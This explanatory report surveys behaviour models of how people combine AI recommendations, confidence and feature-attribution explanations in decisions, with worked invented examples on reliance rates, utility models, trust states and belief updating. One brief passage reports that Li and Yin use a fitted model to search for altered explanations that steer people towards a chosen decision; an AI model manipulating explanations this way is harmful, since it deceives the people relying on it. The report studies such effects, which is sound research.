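# Modelling how people combine algorithmic predictions and explanations in their decisions

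## The decision, the data and what a behaviour model predicts

In AI-assisted decision making, an AI system recommends an answer and a person makes the final choice. Many such systems also display an explanation, often a score for how far each fact of the case pushed the AI towards or away from an answer. A behaviour model is a function that gives the probability that a person will make a particular decision, based on what is on the screen. It is fitted to records of the choices people made using such displays. Researchers build these models to learn how much weight people give to the case, the recommendation and the explanation, and to predict what people would do if the display changed.

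Predicting income from census records is a common test task. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) showed participants a profile with seven features, the AI's recommendation and a score for each feature's contribution, then asked whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. In one such trial, with invented values, the AI estimates the probability of a high income at 0.70 and recommends "above $50,000".

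| Feature | Value | Contribution to "above $50,000" |
|---|---|---|
| Marital status | Married | +0.18 |
| Occupation | Executive or managerial | +0.14 |
| Education | Bachelor's degree | +0.09 |
| Age | 45 | +0.07 |
| Gender | Male | +0.03 |
| Hours per week | 40 | −0.02 |
| Work type | Private employer | −0.04 |

The seven facts are the task features, x. The recommendation, yᵐ, is +1 for "above" and −1 for "below", so here yᵐ = +1. AI confidence, cᵐ, is the AI's reported probability that its recommendation is correct, here 0.70. The seven scores are the feature attribution, e, which has one entry for each entry of x. The participant's final decision, yʰ, is also +1 or −1, and y is the correct answer.

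The object to model is then

P(yʰ | x, yᵐ, e)

or in words, the probability of each final decision given the case, the recommendation and the explanation. It has to be a probability because two people in front of the same screen can choose differently, and so can one person on two different days. Li and Yin's model has no input for confidence. Where the display includes it, cᵐ joins the list after the bar.

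### Reading the scores

The scores above imitate SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based on a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. SHAP starts from a base value, the AI's average output, which is the best guess about a person of whom one knows nothing. Suppose the base value is 0.25. The seven scores add up to +0.45, and 0.25 + 0.45 = 0.70, the AI's output for this person. The same sum works for every case:

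f(x) = b + e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ

where f(x) is the AI's output and b the base value. So SHAP scores sum to the AI's output minus its average output. (This tidy property causes trouble when an analyst tries to estimate the effect of the scores separately from the effect of the recommendation.)

A single score is harder to interpret, because the amount a fact adds depends on which facts the AI already has. Suppose a profile has only two features, and the expected output is 0.25 when neither is known. Marital status alone raises it to 0.40, occupation alone to 0.45, and the two together to 0.70. Marital status therefore adds 0.15 if it comes first and 0.25 if it comes after occupation. SHAP averages over the possible orders and gives it 0.20. Occupation gets the average of 0.20 and 0.30, which is 0.25, and the two scores again sum to 0.45, the full rise from 0.25 to 0.70. Seven features have 5,040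 possible orders, so software usually approximates the average.

On a bar chart, the length of each bar shows the size of a score, and its colour or direction shows the sign. Readers can easily misread the chart if they forget the base value. For another profile, whose scores sum to +0.15, the bars lean towards "above", but the output is only 0.40, so the AI recommends "below" with a confidence of 0.60. In their own census study, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020, *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*) addressed this problem by drawing the base chance as an extra bar and telling participants that a person with average values on every attribute was unlikely to earn above $50,000. Li and Yin use only the sign of the summed scores to check whether an altered explanation still supports the recommendation. Their check would class the bars of this second profile as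 contradicting the AI's recommendation, even though the same AI produced them.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), the other widely used method, gets its scores by regression. It makes many variants of the case by switching features off, records the AI's output for each, gives more weight to variants close to the original, and fits a linear model to the results, using the coefficients as the scores. A LIME bar is read much like a SHAP bar, with its length showing the size of a feature's effect and its sign showing the direction. But Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME sets its weighting and complexity penalty by rule of thumb, so its scores may not add up to the AI's output.

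Neither method can claim to give the true account of the prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every such score depends on choices the user rarely sees, above all the choice of what to compare the case with, which may be a row of zeros, the population mean, or a sample of the training data. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They also warn against reading the scores causally. The +0.14 for occupation does not measure how the AI's output would change if this man changed jobs. A behaviour model should therefore treat e as part of the display, and the analyst has to record it exactly as the participant saw it, because two participants can see quite different bars for the same x and the same yᵐ.

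Attribution scores are signed, so they show the direction of a feature's influence as well as its size. In this report, feature importance means the size only, though the field uses the term loosely, and Lundberg and Lee call signed SHAP values a measure of importance. *CoAX* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared the two displays and built the importance version by keeping only the scores that support the AI's prediction and setting the rest to zero. In the trial above, the scores for hours and work type would become zero, and a participant could no longer see that anything counted against a high income. The participant would also have to work out unaided which way "married" or "45" pushes the prediction.

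### Accepting and rejecting as conditional rates

A person accepts the recommendation when their decision matches it (yʰ = yᵐ) and rejects it otherwise. Reliance refers to this behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how studies measure the two, Raees and Papangelis (2026) note that people may have to rely on a system they do not much trust.

How often someone accepts says little about whether they accept at the right moments. Li and Yin therefore use two fractions with different denominators:

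overreliance = P(yʰ = yᵐ | yᵐ ≠ y)

underreliance = P(yʰ ≠ yᵐ | yᵐ = y)

Overreliance is the share of wrong recommendations that the person accepts, and underreliance is the share of right recommendations that the person rejects. The ten invented decisions below are enough to compute both. The column of first answers shows what the person answered before seeing the AI's output.

| Case | Correct answer y | AI yᵐ | First answer | Final yʰ | Outcome |
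|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | Accepts, AI right |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | Accepts, AI right |
| 3 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | Accepts, AI right |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | Rejects, AI right |
| 5 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | Accepts, AI right |
| 6 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | Rejects, AI right |
| 7 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | Accepts, AI wrong |
| 8 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | Rejects, AI wrong |
| 9 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | Accepts, AI wrong |
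| 10 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | Rejects, AI wrong |

The person accepts six of ten recommendations and rejects four, so the acceptance rate is 0.60 and the rejection rate is 0.40. The AI is wrong in cases 7 to 10, and the person accepts two of those four, so overreliance is 0.50. The AI is right in cases 1 to 6, and the person rejects two of those six, so underreliance is 0.33. If the same person worked with an AI that is right nine times in ten, their acceptance rate would rise to 0.65 even though their overreliance and underreliance stayed the same.

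Case 9 counts as overreliance even though the person gave the same wrong answer as the AI before seeing the AI's. Raees and Papangelis report this as a standing objection to the definition, which cannot separate people whom the AI misled from people who made the same mistake unaided. The rival formulas in their appendix divide by the number of cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's, which here is seven (cases 3 to 8 and case 10). Only in case 7 did the person change a correct first answer to a wrong one, so overreliance for the same ten decisions falls from 0.50 to 1/7, or 0.14, and underreliance becomes 2/7, or 0.29. Comparing rates across studies therefore requires checking the denominator first.

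The rival formulas need a first answer, given before the person sees the AI's output. Li and Yin's participants never gave one, because they saw the AI's output together with the case. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) did collect first answers in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, where participants predicted which university students would drop out. When the AI disagreed with their first answer, participants switched to the AI's answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong, so they could tell good advice from bad, but not very well.

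### From weights to a probability

Logistic regression is the simplest suitable behaviour model. A weighted sum of inputs can be any number, but a probability must be between 0 and 1, so the model adds up effects on the log-odds scale. If an event has probability p, its odds are p/(1−p), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The log-odds are 0 for a probability of 0.5, about 1 for 0.73 and about −1 for 0.27. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns log-odds z back into a probability.

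Take a model with three terms, one for education (x₁, in standard deviations above the mean), one for the recommendation, and one for the education score in the explanation (e₁):

log-odds of yʰ = +1: z = 0.4·x₁ + 0.8·yᵐ + 5·e₁

The weights are again invented. For a profile one standard deviation above the mean in education, with yᵐ = +1 and e₁ = +0.09, the terms are 0.4, 0.8 and 0.45. They sum to 1.65, and σ(1.65) = 0.84, so the model predicts that 84 of 100 such decisions will be "above $50,000". Since yᵐ is +1, 0.84 is also the probability of acceptance (for yᵐ = −1, it would be one minus the result). If the education bar changes to −0.09 and everything else stays the same, the sum falls to 0.75 and the probability to 0.68.

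The sizes of the weights are not directly comparable because the inputs have different units. The weight on e₁ is 5, but a typical bar is only a few hundredths long, so its contribution to the log-odds is small. Flipping the recommendation from −1 to +1 changes that input by two, which shifts the log-odds by 1.6.

Converting log-odds back to probabilities also needs care, because the effect of a given change depends on the starting probability. Adding 0.45 to the log-odds raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.61, but raises 0.95 only to 0.97. Spillner and colleagues fitted a logistic model to switching and found a coefficient of 1.597 for bar-chart explanations compared with no explanation. The exponential of 1.597 is 4.9, and they write that participants were 4.9 times as likely to switch, but it is the *odds* of switching that are 4.9 times as high. At the model's reference point, the probability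 of switching rises from about 0.36 without an explanation to about 0.74 with a bar chart, which is about twice as likely. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% interval for the odds multiplier that runs from 1.2 to 20.7.

Li and Yin replace the weighted sum with a small neural network, which can represent nonlinear effects and interactions between inputs that a weighted sum cannot. The network still predicts P(yʰ | x, yᵐ, e).

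### What a fitted model adds to group averages

Most experiments on explanations compare averages. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, measured how often participants gave up their own prediction for the AI's, and found no significant difference between those who saw SHAP-style bars and those who saw only the recommendation. This is weak evidence of no effect, because the group with bars had only nine people. Even with a large group, an average could hide opposite effects. In some charts every bar points the same way, while in others the bars are evenly split. If the one-sided charts made people accept the AI's prediction more often and the split charts made them accept it less often, the average could stay the same even though the explanations strongly affected individual decisions.

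For each trial, a fitted model uses the profile, the recommendation and the bars to predict the probability of a decision, which the analyst can compare with what the participant did. Expected overreliance is the average predicted probability of acceptance over the trials where the AI was wrong. Each input has its own weight, so the analyst can separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the bars, provided the two vary separately in the data.

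The model can also predict decisions for displays that nobody has seen yet, such as the reversed education bar. Li and Yin use their model to search for altered explanations that would steer people towards a chosen decision, and Rawshan and colleagues run virtual experiments on a fitted model where real participants would cost too much. These predictions are extrapolations, and only new choices by real people can confirm them.

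Not every model does this. Spillner and colleagues' regression also works on single trials, but its input for the explanation is only the format: none, highlighting, text or bar chart. It can't predict the effect of one bar changing sign, because the explanation's scores aren't an input.

### Deciding a case and guessing the AI's output

Many studies of explanations use a different task, forward simulation. The participant sees the case, usually with an explanation but without the AI's recommendation, and guesses what the AI will output. The right answer is therefore yᵐ instead of y. If the married executive in the opening trial really earned $38,000, "above" would still be the right answer in forward simulation because it is what the AI predicts, though it would be the wrong decision about the case.

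People use the explanation differently in each task. In forward simulation, SHAP bars with a base value nearly reveal the answer, since the guesser only has to add them up. When planning their experiment on explanations, Zhang and colleagues dropped the version with a hidden prediction because participants could read the prediction off the bars. When people decide the case, the sum of the bars adds no information because the recommendation is already on the screen. They need to know whether the AI is right this time, and a person can understand perfectly how it reached its recommendation and still have good grounds to reject it.

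Rawshan and colleagues chose forward simulation because they believe people must understand an AI before they can work well with it. This is reasonable, but Spillner and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Buçinca and others in which results from proxy tasks did not predict results from real decisions. An analyst can fit the same logistic formula to either kind of data, but the weight on e will measure how people decode the AI in forward-simulation data and how far the bars move people's own decisions in decision data.

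## How people weigh an AI prediction against their own judgement

People deciding a case usually have their own opinion about it, which the AI's recommendation either supports or contradicts. How they weigh the two is easiest to model when they see only the case, the recommendation and the AI's confidence, with no explanation. Wang, Lu and Yin (2022) built a family of behaviour models for this setting in *Will You Accept the AI Recommendation?*, using components from economic models of choice under risk. Each model assigns a value to accepting the recommendation and another to rejecting it, then converts the two values into a probability of acceptance.

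### The value of accepting and of rejecting

Suppose a right decision earns one point and a wrong one costs β points. If the AI is right with probability c, the expected values, or utilities, are

U(accept) = c − β(1 − c) = (1 + β)c − β

U(reject) = (1 − c) − βc = 1 − (1 + β)c

The second line holds because rejecting one of two labels means choosing the other, which is right whenever the AI is wrong. With c = 0.8 and β = 0.5, accepting is worth 0.7 points and rejecting is worth −0.2. The difference is (1 + β)(2c − 1), which is positive whenever c is above 0.5. A larger penalty increases the difference but never changes which action is better, since the person can't abstain.

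An AI that recommends the more probable of two labels never has a confidence below 0.5. A person who took that confidence at face value and had no opinion of their own would therefore do best to accept every recommendation. People do reject some recommendations, so the model needs another component.

One candidate is that people distort probabilities. Prospect theory, a well-known account of how people depart from expected utility, holds that they respond to probabilities nonlinearly, and Wang and colleagues use this weighting function:

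w(p) = pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With k = 1, the stated probability is unchanged. With k = 0.5, a stated 0.8 feels like 0.67, and with k = 2 it feels like 0.94. The function multiplies the log-odds by k. Since k is positive, a probability above 0.5 always stays above 0.5, so distortion can make accepting look less attractive but never worse than rejecting.

### Four rules for merging two opinions

Let q be the probability that the AI's recommendation is right, according to the person's independent judgement. Someone who would have chosen the other label with a confidence of 0.6 has q = 0.4. Suppose the AI's confidence is 0.8. Wang and colleagues tried four rules for combining q with the AI's confidence.

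For opinions of 0.8 and 0.4, averaging gives the midpoint, 0.60. Naive Bayes treats the opinions as independent pieces of evidence and multiplies their odds. A probability of 0.8 is odds of 4, and 0.4 is odds of 2/3, so the product is 2.67, a probability of 0.73. Under this rule, two opinions that agree reinforce each other, which makes sense if the person and the AI reached their answers by separate routes, but less so if both worked from the same seven facts.

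The third rule averages the log-odds. Those of 0.8 and 0.4 are 1.39 and −0.41, with a mean of 0.49, or a probability of 0.62. Adjusted naive Bayes, the fourth rule, shrinks each opinion towards 0.5 before multiplying the odds, by an amount that depends on a parameter γ between 0 and 1. In log-odds it is

log-odds(merged) = γ · [log-odds(c) + log-odds(q)]

With γ = 1 this is naive Bayes. With γ = 0.5 it is half the sum, or the mean, so it gives 0.62 again. Three of the four rules, all except averaging, are therefore the same formula with different amounts of shrinkage.

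| Rule | AI 0.8, person 0.4 | AI 0.6, person 0.6 | AI 0.8, person 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Naive Bayes (γ = 1) | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| Mean log-odds (γ = 0.5) | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.22 |

The choice of rule makes little difference when the person and the AI disagree mildly, but it makes a large difference when the person is almost certain that the AI is wrong, as in the last column.

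### From values to a choice

The merged probability replaces c in the two utilities. For 0.62 and β = 0.5, accepting is worth 0.43 and rejecting 0.07. The selection step then allows for the fact that people don't always take the better option. The crudest version, called ε-greedy, has them take it with a fixed probability, however large or small the advantage. The logit version makes mistakes rarer as the advantage grows:

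P(accept) = σ(δ · [U(accept) − U(reject)])

where δ is the person's sensitivity to the difference. With δ = 3, the log-odds are 3 × 0.36 = 1.08, and the probability of acceptance is about 0.75. If δ were 0, the person would toss a coin. A third version, the double hurdle, adds a probability π that the person simply repeats the previous trial's action, accepting again or rejecting again out of habit.

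Wang and colleagues also use the person's independent judgement a second time, when the person chooses whether to accept the AI's prediction. Agreement with the AI raises the probability of accepting and disagreement lowers it, in proportion to the person's confidence. They use one parameter for accepting and another for rejecting. Once the probabilities of accepting and rejecting are rescaled to sum to one, the adjustment adds λ(q − 0.5) to the log-odds of acceptance, where λ is the sum of the two parameters. With λ = 4 and q = 0.4, the log-odds in the example fall from 1.08 to 0.68 and the probability of acceptance falls from 0.75 to 0.66.

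### The loan experiment

To compare the combinations, Wang and colleagues recruited online workers to predict whether loan applicants would default. After they removed inattentive participants, 404 remained, who each judged 40 loans. For each loan, participants saw seven facts, such as the interest rate and the applicant's credit score, along with the AI's prediction and confidence. Participants knew that the confidence was calibrated, so that predictions made with 0.8 confidence were right about 80% of the time. They earned 10 points for a right answer. For a wrong one, the 190 people in the low-penalty condition (β = 0.5) lost 5 points and the 214 in the high-penalty condition (β = 2) lost 20. Nobody learned during the task whether an answer was right.

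The participants never gave an independent judgement, so q is what an average person would think of each loan, as estimated from a pilot study with other people.

All models without q predicted people's choices worse than a plain logistic regression on the task features, the recommendation and AI confidence. The best of them used ε-greedy selection, which here amounts to a constant acceptance rate because accepting always has the higher utility. Adding q to the selection step improved every combination, and adding it to the utilities improved the combinations with logit selection. The estimate of π was zero, so there was no sign that people repeated their last action out of habit.

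The best model in both conditions used adjusted naive Bayes and the second adjustment at the moment of choice. Its average negative log-likelihood on held-out participants matched that of the logistic regression and varied less between groups of participants. Both models use the same information, but the theory-based model reduces the facts of the loan to q, the opinion of an average person, without losing accuracy. This is decent evidence that the facts affect acceptance through people's opinions, but weak evidence for the model's specific use of utilities and distorted probabilities, since the logistic regression predicts equally well without them.

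Wang and colleagues' estimates of k alone can't show that people distort probabilities differently when the stakes change. They estimate k at 1.99 under the low penalty and 0.63 under the high one, and conclude that people exaggerate probabilities when little is at stake and flatten them when a lot is. But in their best model, k multiplies log-odds that γ has already multiplied, so only the product kγ affects the predictions. For example, a model with k = 2 and γ = 0.4 makes the same predictions as one with k = 1 and γ = 0.8.

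Their comparison of the final belief in the AI avoids this problem because it uses the product. For most combinations of AI confidence and own opinion, that belief was lower under the high penalty. They take this to mean that higher stakes make people doubt the AI. But people may instead have become less sure in general, without doubting the AI in particular. A change in kγ can only move the belief towards 0.5 or away from it, and most combinations start above 0.5 because AI confidence does. The second adjustment also changed. Under the high penalty, agreement raised acceptance more and disagreement lowered it more, especially when people were confident in their own opinion.

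### People who do not move at all

When people can state their opinion on a scale, many don't shift it after seeing the AI's, although every merging rule above implies that everyone shifts at least a little. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022), participants placed a pointer between two answers, saw the advice as a mark on the same scale, and could then adjust the pointer. The four tasks were dating paintings, recognising cities, spotting sarcasm and predicting income, with 32 questions each and 49 to 79 participants per task. The share of answers that changed by more than a small amount ranged from 35% for sarcasm to 56% for cities.

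Their behaviour model therefore has two stages. An activation model gives the probability that the person changes the answer at all, and an integration model gives the size of the change among those who do. Both are small neural networks with the same twelve inputs, including the confidence of the first answer, the confidence of the advice, whether the two agree, and the person's age and sex. Suppose the scale runs from −1 to +1 and a person starts at +0.3. If the activation probability is 0.5 and the predicted change is −0.6, half of such people stay at +0.3 and half end at −0.3. A merging rule fitted to the average would put them all at 0 and describe them as undecided, although they are split between two opposite answers.

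On held-out participants, the activation model ranked a randomly chosen changed answer above a randomly chosen unchanged one at least 81% of the time. The integration model explained 73% of the variance in the size of changes. Changes were largest when confident advice contradicted the first answer. Advice that agreed with the first answer mainly made hesitant people more confident.

The data show only whether a person changed their answer, so the first stage counts someone who thinks hard about the advice but keeps their original answer as not activated. Instead of using a real AI, Vodrahalli and colleagues averaged the answers of earlier participants and presented the result as AI advice with about 80% accuracy. The source of the advice didn't matter much for their purpose, which was to build a model that could help choose the confidence an AI should display.

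### Trust that changes from trial to trial

Apart from the habit term, which came out at zero, the models so far have no memory. A participant who has just watched the AI make two mistakes gets the same predicted probability as one who has just watched it succeed. *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li, Lu and Yin, 2023) added memory with a hidden Markov model, in which a person is always in one of a few trust states that the analyst can't observe but can infer from the person's choices. One set of probabilities gives the starting state, based on the person's background and the first task. A second gives the chance of moving between states, based on the current task and the latest feedback. A third gives the chance of accepting in each state, which can also depend on the task and the feedback.

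In an invented example, a person accepts the AI's recommendation with probability 0.3 in a low-trust state, 0.6 in a medium one and 0.9 in a high one. If a person in the high state sees the AI make a mistake and has a 30% chance of dropping to medium, the predicted probability of accepting the next recommendation is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.81.

Li and colleagues fitted the model to 245 people who each judged 20 income profiles. The rewards and penalties matched those of the loan study, but the display left out the AI's confidence, and participants learned after every decision whether it was right. The AI was wrong on five of the 20 profiles. A version with three states fitted best. Li and colleagues ordered the states by acceptance rate and named them low, medium and high trust, so "trust" is an interpretation of the choices, and the model does not measure it directly.

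People in the high state who had accepted the AI's previous recommendation were 15 percentage points more likely to stay there if it had been right than if it had been wrong. Correct recommendations did little to move people to a higher state, though they had a slight effect on people who had rejected them. Under the high penalty, people were between 1.6 and 4.3 percentage points more likely to stay in whatever state they were in.

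The hidden Markov model predicted individual choices better than logistic regression, two machine-learning methods, a model with an explicit formula for trust, and a cost-benefit model adapted from the one for loans. The last comparison is only limited evidence against the cost-benefit approach, because the adapted version replaced AI confidence with the AI's recent success rate and left out the person's own opinion, which had made the loan models competitive. The result does show that history matters when people get feedback. When Li and colleagues removed feedback from either the movement between states or the choice within a state, accuracy fell significantly.

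### A gate set by the person's confidence

Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, propose a rule in which the person's confidence decides whether the AI has any influence. An earlier version from 2024 had a single threshold τ: people whose confidence in their own answer exceeds τ keep it, and everyone else adopts the AI's answer. The 2026 rule makes the second part a matter of chance:

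- if own confidence is above τ, the final decision is the person's own answer
- if it is at or below τ, the final decision is the AI's answer with probability r, and otherwise the person's own

The probability r is one minus the rate at which the AI contradicts the person on cases where the person is confident. If the AI disagrees with 20% of someone's confident answers, then r = 0.8. With τ = 0.7, the person in the loan example, who favours the other label with a confidence of 0.6, would switch to the AI's answer 80% of the time. At a confidence of 0.75, the same person would never switch. The rule does not include the AI's confidence, so the person is equally likely to switch whether that confidence is 0.55 or 0.99.

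Under this rule, an AI that corrects people's confident mistakes loses influence on the cases where they are unsure and could use its help. In the loan models, a disagreement on one case has no effect on the next. Amin and colleagues assumed the rule and did not fit it to recorded choices. They report that a pair of AI models designed around it raised team accuracy on an image task from 69% to 75%, but the human half of the team was a simulation that followed the rule, so the result shows what would happen if people behaved this way.

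### How far beliefs move

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) directly measured how far advice shifted people's opinions, which is hard to tell from records of whether they accepted or rejected it. The DGP, or data-generating process, is here whatever produces the advice. The researchers showed 377 people 160 photographs of faces and asked for the probability that each person was over 21. Participants then saw an "AI Assistant" prediction that the person was more likely over or more likely under 21, with no confidence given, and could revise their number. This gave 60,252 pairs of beliefs from before and after the advice, which economists call priors and posteriors.

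In 78.6% of the pairs, the two numbers were identical. The average change depended heavily on the probability of "over" that people started with. When they started at 0.9 or higher and the AI also predicted "over", the average change was 0.008. When they started at 0.1 or lower and the AI predicted "over", the average rose from 0.025 to 0.318. People who started just below 0.5 moved by about 0.08. On average, people stopped moving above a starting probability of 0.62 when the AI predicted "over", and below 0.31 when it predicted "under".

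Kovach and colleagues fitted several formulas to these data. Their quasi-Bayesian rule adds log-odds, as naive Bayes does, but gives separate weights to the person's prior and the advice, and includes a constant. The contraction rule moves everyone's belief a fixed fraction of the way towards a target belief. Under inertial updating, people keep their belief if it already fits the recommendation, and otherwise move part of the way to the nearest belief that does. That nearest belief is 0.5 in the simple form of the rule and is estimated from the data in the subjective form (0.68 for "over"). Their estimates give the following posteriors after an "over" recommendation.

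| | Prior 0.025 | Prior 0.45 | Prior 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed average | 0.32 | about 0.53 | almost no change |
| Quasi-Bayesian | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| Contraction | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Inertial, simple | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.95 |
| Inertial, subjective | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.95 |

The quasi-Bayesian rule predicts too little movement from people who are nearly certain and too much from people who are undecided. This counts against the merging rules in the loan models, because naive Bayes, mean log-odds and the adjusted version all add log-odds in the same way. Shrinking the person's own log-odds more strongly would produce the large movement on the left of the table, but it would also pull a confident person back towards 0.5 when the AI agrees with them, which does not happen in the data. Simple averaging is a contraction rule with a weight of one half and AI confidence as the target,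 so it can account for the left column but not the right.

The quasi-Bayesian rule predicted held-out data worst, with a mean squared error of 0.0402, compared with 0.0336 for both contraction and simple inertial updating and 0.0330 for the subjective form. A rule based on log-odds could fail because people who report 0% don't literally mean it, so Kovach and colleagues also let the true prior lie away from zero and one. The ranking stayed the same. Half the participants were given the AI's accuracy and its success rate for each age group, and they revised their beliefs in much the same way as the rest, so a lack of information about the AI doesn't explain the result either.

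Individuals differ, however. Kovach and colleagues classified about a third of participants as following the quasi-Bayesian rule and about two thirds as following subjective inertial updating. People gave the AI's advice more weight when they thought the AI was more accurate, and less when they were more confident in their own first estimates. These findings agree in direction with both the trust-state model and the confidence gate.

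The strict form of the gate is still wrong about beliefs, because people who are almost certain move more than anyone else when the AI contradicts them, but it could be nearly right about decisions. Participants who gave at least a 90% chance of "over" and then heard "under" dropped from an average of 97.6% to 77.6%, a large shift that still left the average above 50%. For the same reason, a log-odds rule can predict acceptance and rejection tolerably well while misjudging how far people moved. These averages don't show how many individuals crossed the midpoint.

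The two-stage model fits the unchanged reports best. Because it takes into account whether the advice agrees with a person's first answer, it can capture that people mostly keep their answer when the AI confirms it. Inertial updating also predicts no change in those cases, but it implies that when the AI disagrees, a person always moves the same fraction of the way towards its prediction. When inertial updating is fitted to averages, it can't distinguish a group in which everyone moves a third of the way from one in which a third of the people move all the way and the rest don't move.

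### Inertia or learning

A second 2026 study found that people's estimates of an AI's accuracy also often stayed the same. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed 7,200 trials from 240 people who used an AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each trial, participants saw whether the AI had been right, then reported how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of trials, the report did not change.

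The natural benchmark is a running estimate. If a person starts at 0.70 and holds that belief as firmly as if it rested on ten earlier observations, one mistake should lower it to 7/11, or 0.64. Biswas and colleagues regressed the reported changes on the changes this benchmark implies, so a slope of 1 would mean that people changed their reports by as much as the benchmark does. Among the reports that changed, the slope was 0.949. Over all trials it was 0.494, which can look like learning at half speed, because that figure includes the reports that did not change.

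Selecting the reports that changed also selects the larger changes, so a high slope among them does not show that people learn almost perfectly whenever they learn. If people move the slider only when their opinion has shifted noticeably, that slope will be high even if their learning is sluggish overall. A report may stay the same because the person's opinion changed only slightly, because they rounded the number or because they were tired, and Biswas and colleagues present their result only as a description of reports. Reports were more likely to change the further the outcome was from the person's current estimate.

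A model with a few trust states would produce long flat stretches with occasional jumps, whereas a model in which trust shifts a little after every trial needs an added reporting threshold to explain them. But we can't tell from these reports which model is right. Biswas and colleagues compared 18 models on each person's ten trials per task, and "no update" was selected most often, in 35.5% of the sequences they could classify. In simulations, however, their method identified "no update" only 60% of the time when it was the true model, and for most of the other models they tested the figure was below 20%. Li and colleagues derived the trust-state model from choices alone and report no trial-by-trial belief ratings to check its states against.

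## How an explanation changes the weight given to each feature

The models in the previous section have no input for the explanation. Researchers have added one in two ways. The first starts with the weights people give the facts of a case when they decide without the AI, then adjusts those weights based on the AI's output. The second feeds the facts, the recommendation and the explanation's scores into a neural network, which learns how they combine.

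### AI help as a change in weights

The three researchers behind the trust-state model took the first approach a year later. Li, Lu and Yin (2024), in *Decoding AI's Nudge*, assume that a person working alone follows a logistic model:

P(yʰ = +1) = σ(w·x)

Here x is the vector of task features, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, w is the vector of the person's weights, and w·x is the sum of each weight times its feature. For weights of (1.5, −1, 0.5) and a case with x = (1, 0.8, 0.6), the terms are 1.5, −0.8 and 0.3, which sum to 1, so the probability of answering +1 is σ(1) = 0.73. The AI's help acts as a nudge that changes w.

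When the recommendation and its confidence appear together with the case, the formula becomes

P(yʰ = +1) = σ((w + yᵐcᵐδ)·x)

where δ has one entry per feature, and no two entries may have opposite signs. Positive entries describe a person who moves towards the AI's recommendation, and negative entries a person who moves away from it. (The original codes labels as 0 and 1, so it has 2yᵐ − 1 where yᵐ stands here.) Suppose every entry of δ is 0.5 and the AI recommends −1 with a confidence of 0.8. Each weight falls by 0.4, which gives (1.1, −1.4, 0.1). The log-odds fall from 1 to 0.04, and the probability of answering +1 drops from 0.73 to 0.51.

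Li and colleagues interpret this as a change in how relevant the person thinks each feature is. But multiplying out the formula gives log-odds of w·x + yᵐcᵐ(δ·x), which is the unaided judgement plus a push towards the recommendation. Only variation in this push between cases could show that people reweigh the features rather than just add a bonus for the AI's opinion. In this formula, the push grows with the feature values, so the same advice moves people more for a patient with high readings than for one with low readings, even if the advice is "no diabetes". This follows from scaling the features from 0 to 1, and the paper doesn't test it separately.

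Some systems delay the recommendation until the person has given a first answer. The model then has two sets of changes, one for agreement and one for disagreement:

- if the AI agrees with the first answer, P(yʰ = +1) = σ((w + yᵐδₐ)·x)
- if it disagrees, P(yʰ = +1) = σ((w + yᵐδ_d)·x)

The model omits confidence because this display doesn't include it. The analyst can also infer something about w from the first answer, so before applying the change, the model discards any weights that would have led to the other answer.

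### A formula with no setting for "no effect"

In the third kind of display, the person sees which features mattered most to the AI but not what it recommends. Here eᵢ is 1 if the display highlights feature i and 0 if it doesn't, so the explanation is a coarse form of feature importance. The model splits the case into its highlighted and its other features, forms a judgement from each part, and averages the two:

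P(yʰ = +1) = δ·σ(w·(e⊙x)) + (1 − δ)·σ(w·((1 − e)⊙x))

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry, so e⊙x keeps the highlighted features and sets the others to zero. In this formula, δ is a single number between 0 and 1, and a higher value puts more emphasis on the highlighted features.

If the explanation highlights the first feature in the same case, with the same weights, that feature alone gives σ(1.5) = 0.82 and the other two give σ(−0.5) = 0.38. The combined probability is 0.60 with δ = 0.5 and 0.77 with δ = 0.9. The unaided probability was 0.73, so paying equal attention to both parts lowers the probability even though the highlighted feature favours +1.

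The value of δ that leaves the person at 0.73, as if the highlighting had no effect, depends on which feature the display highlights.

| Highlighted feature | Judgement from it alone | Judgement from the other two | δ that gives 0.73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| Second | 0.31 | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| Third | 0.57 | 0.67 | none |

In the last row, both parts favour +1. An unaided person adds up the evidence from both and becomes more confident, reaching 0.73, but the formula averages 0.57 and 0.67, so its result cannot exceed 0.67.

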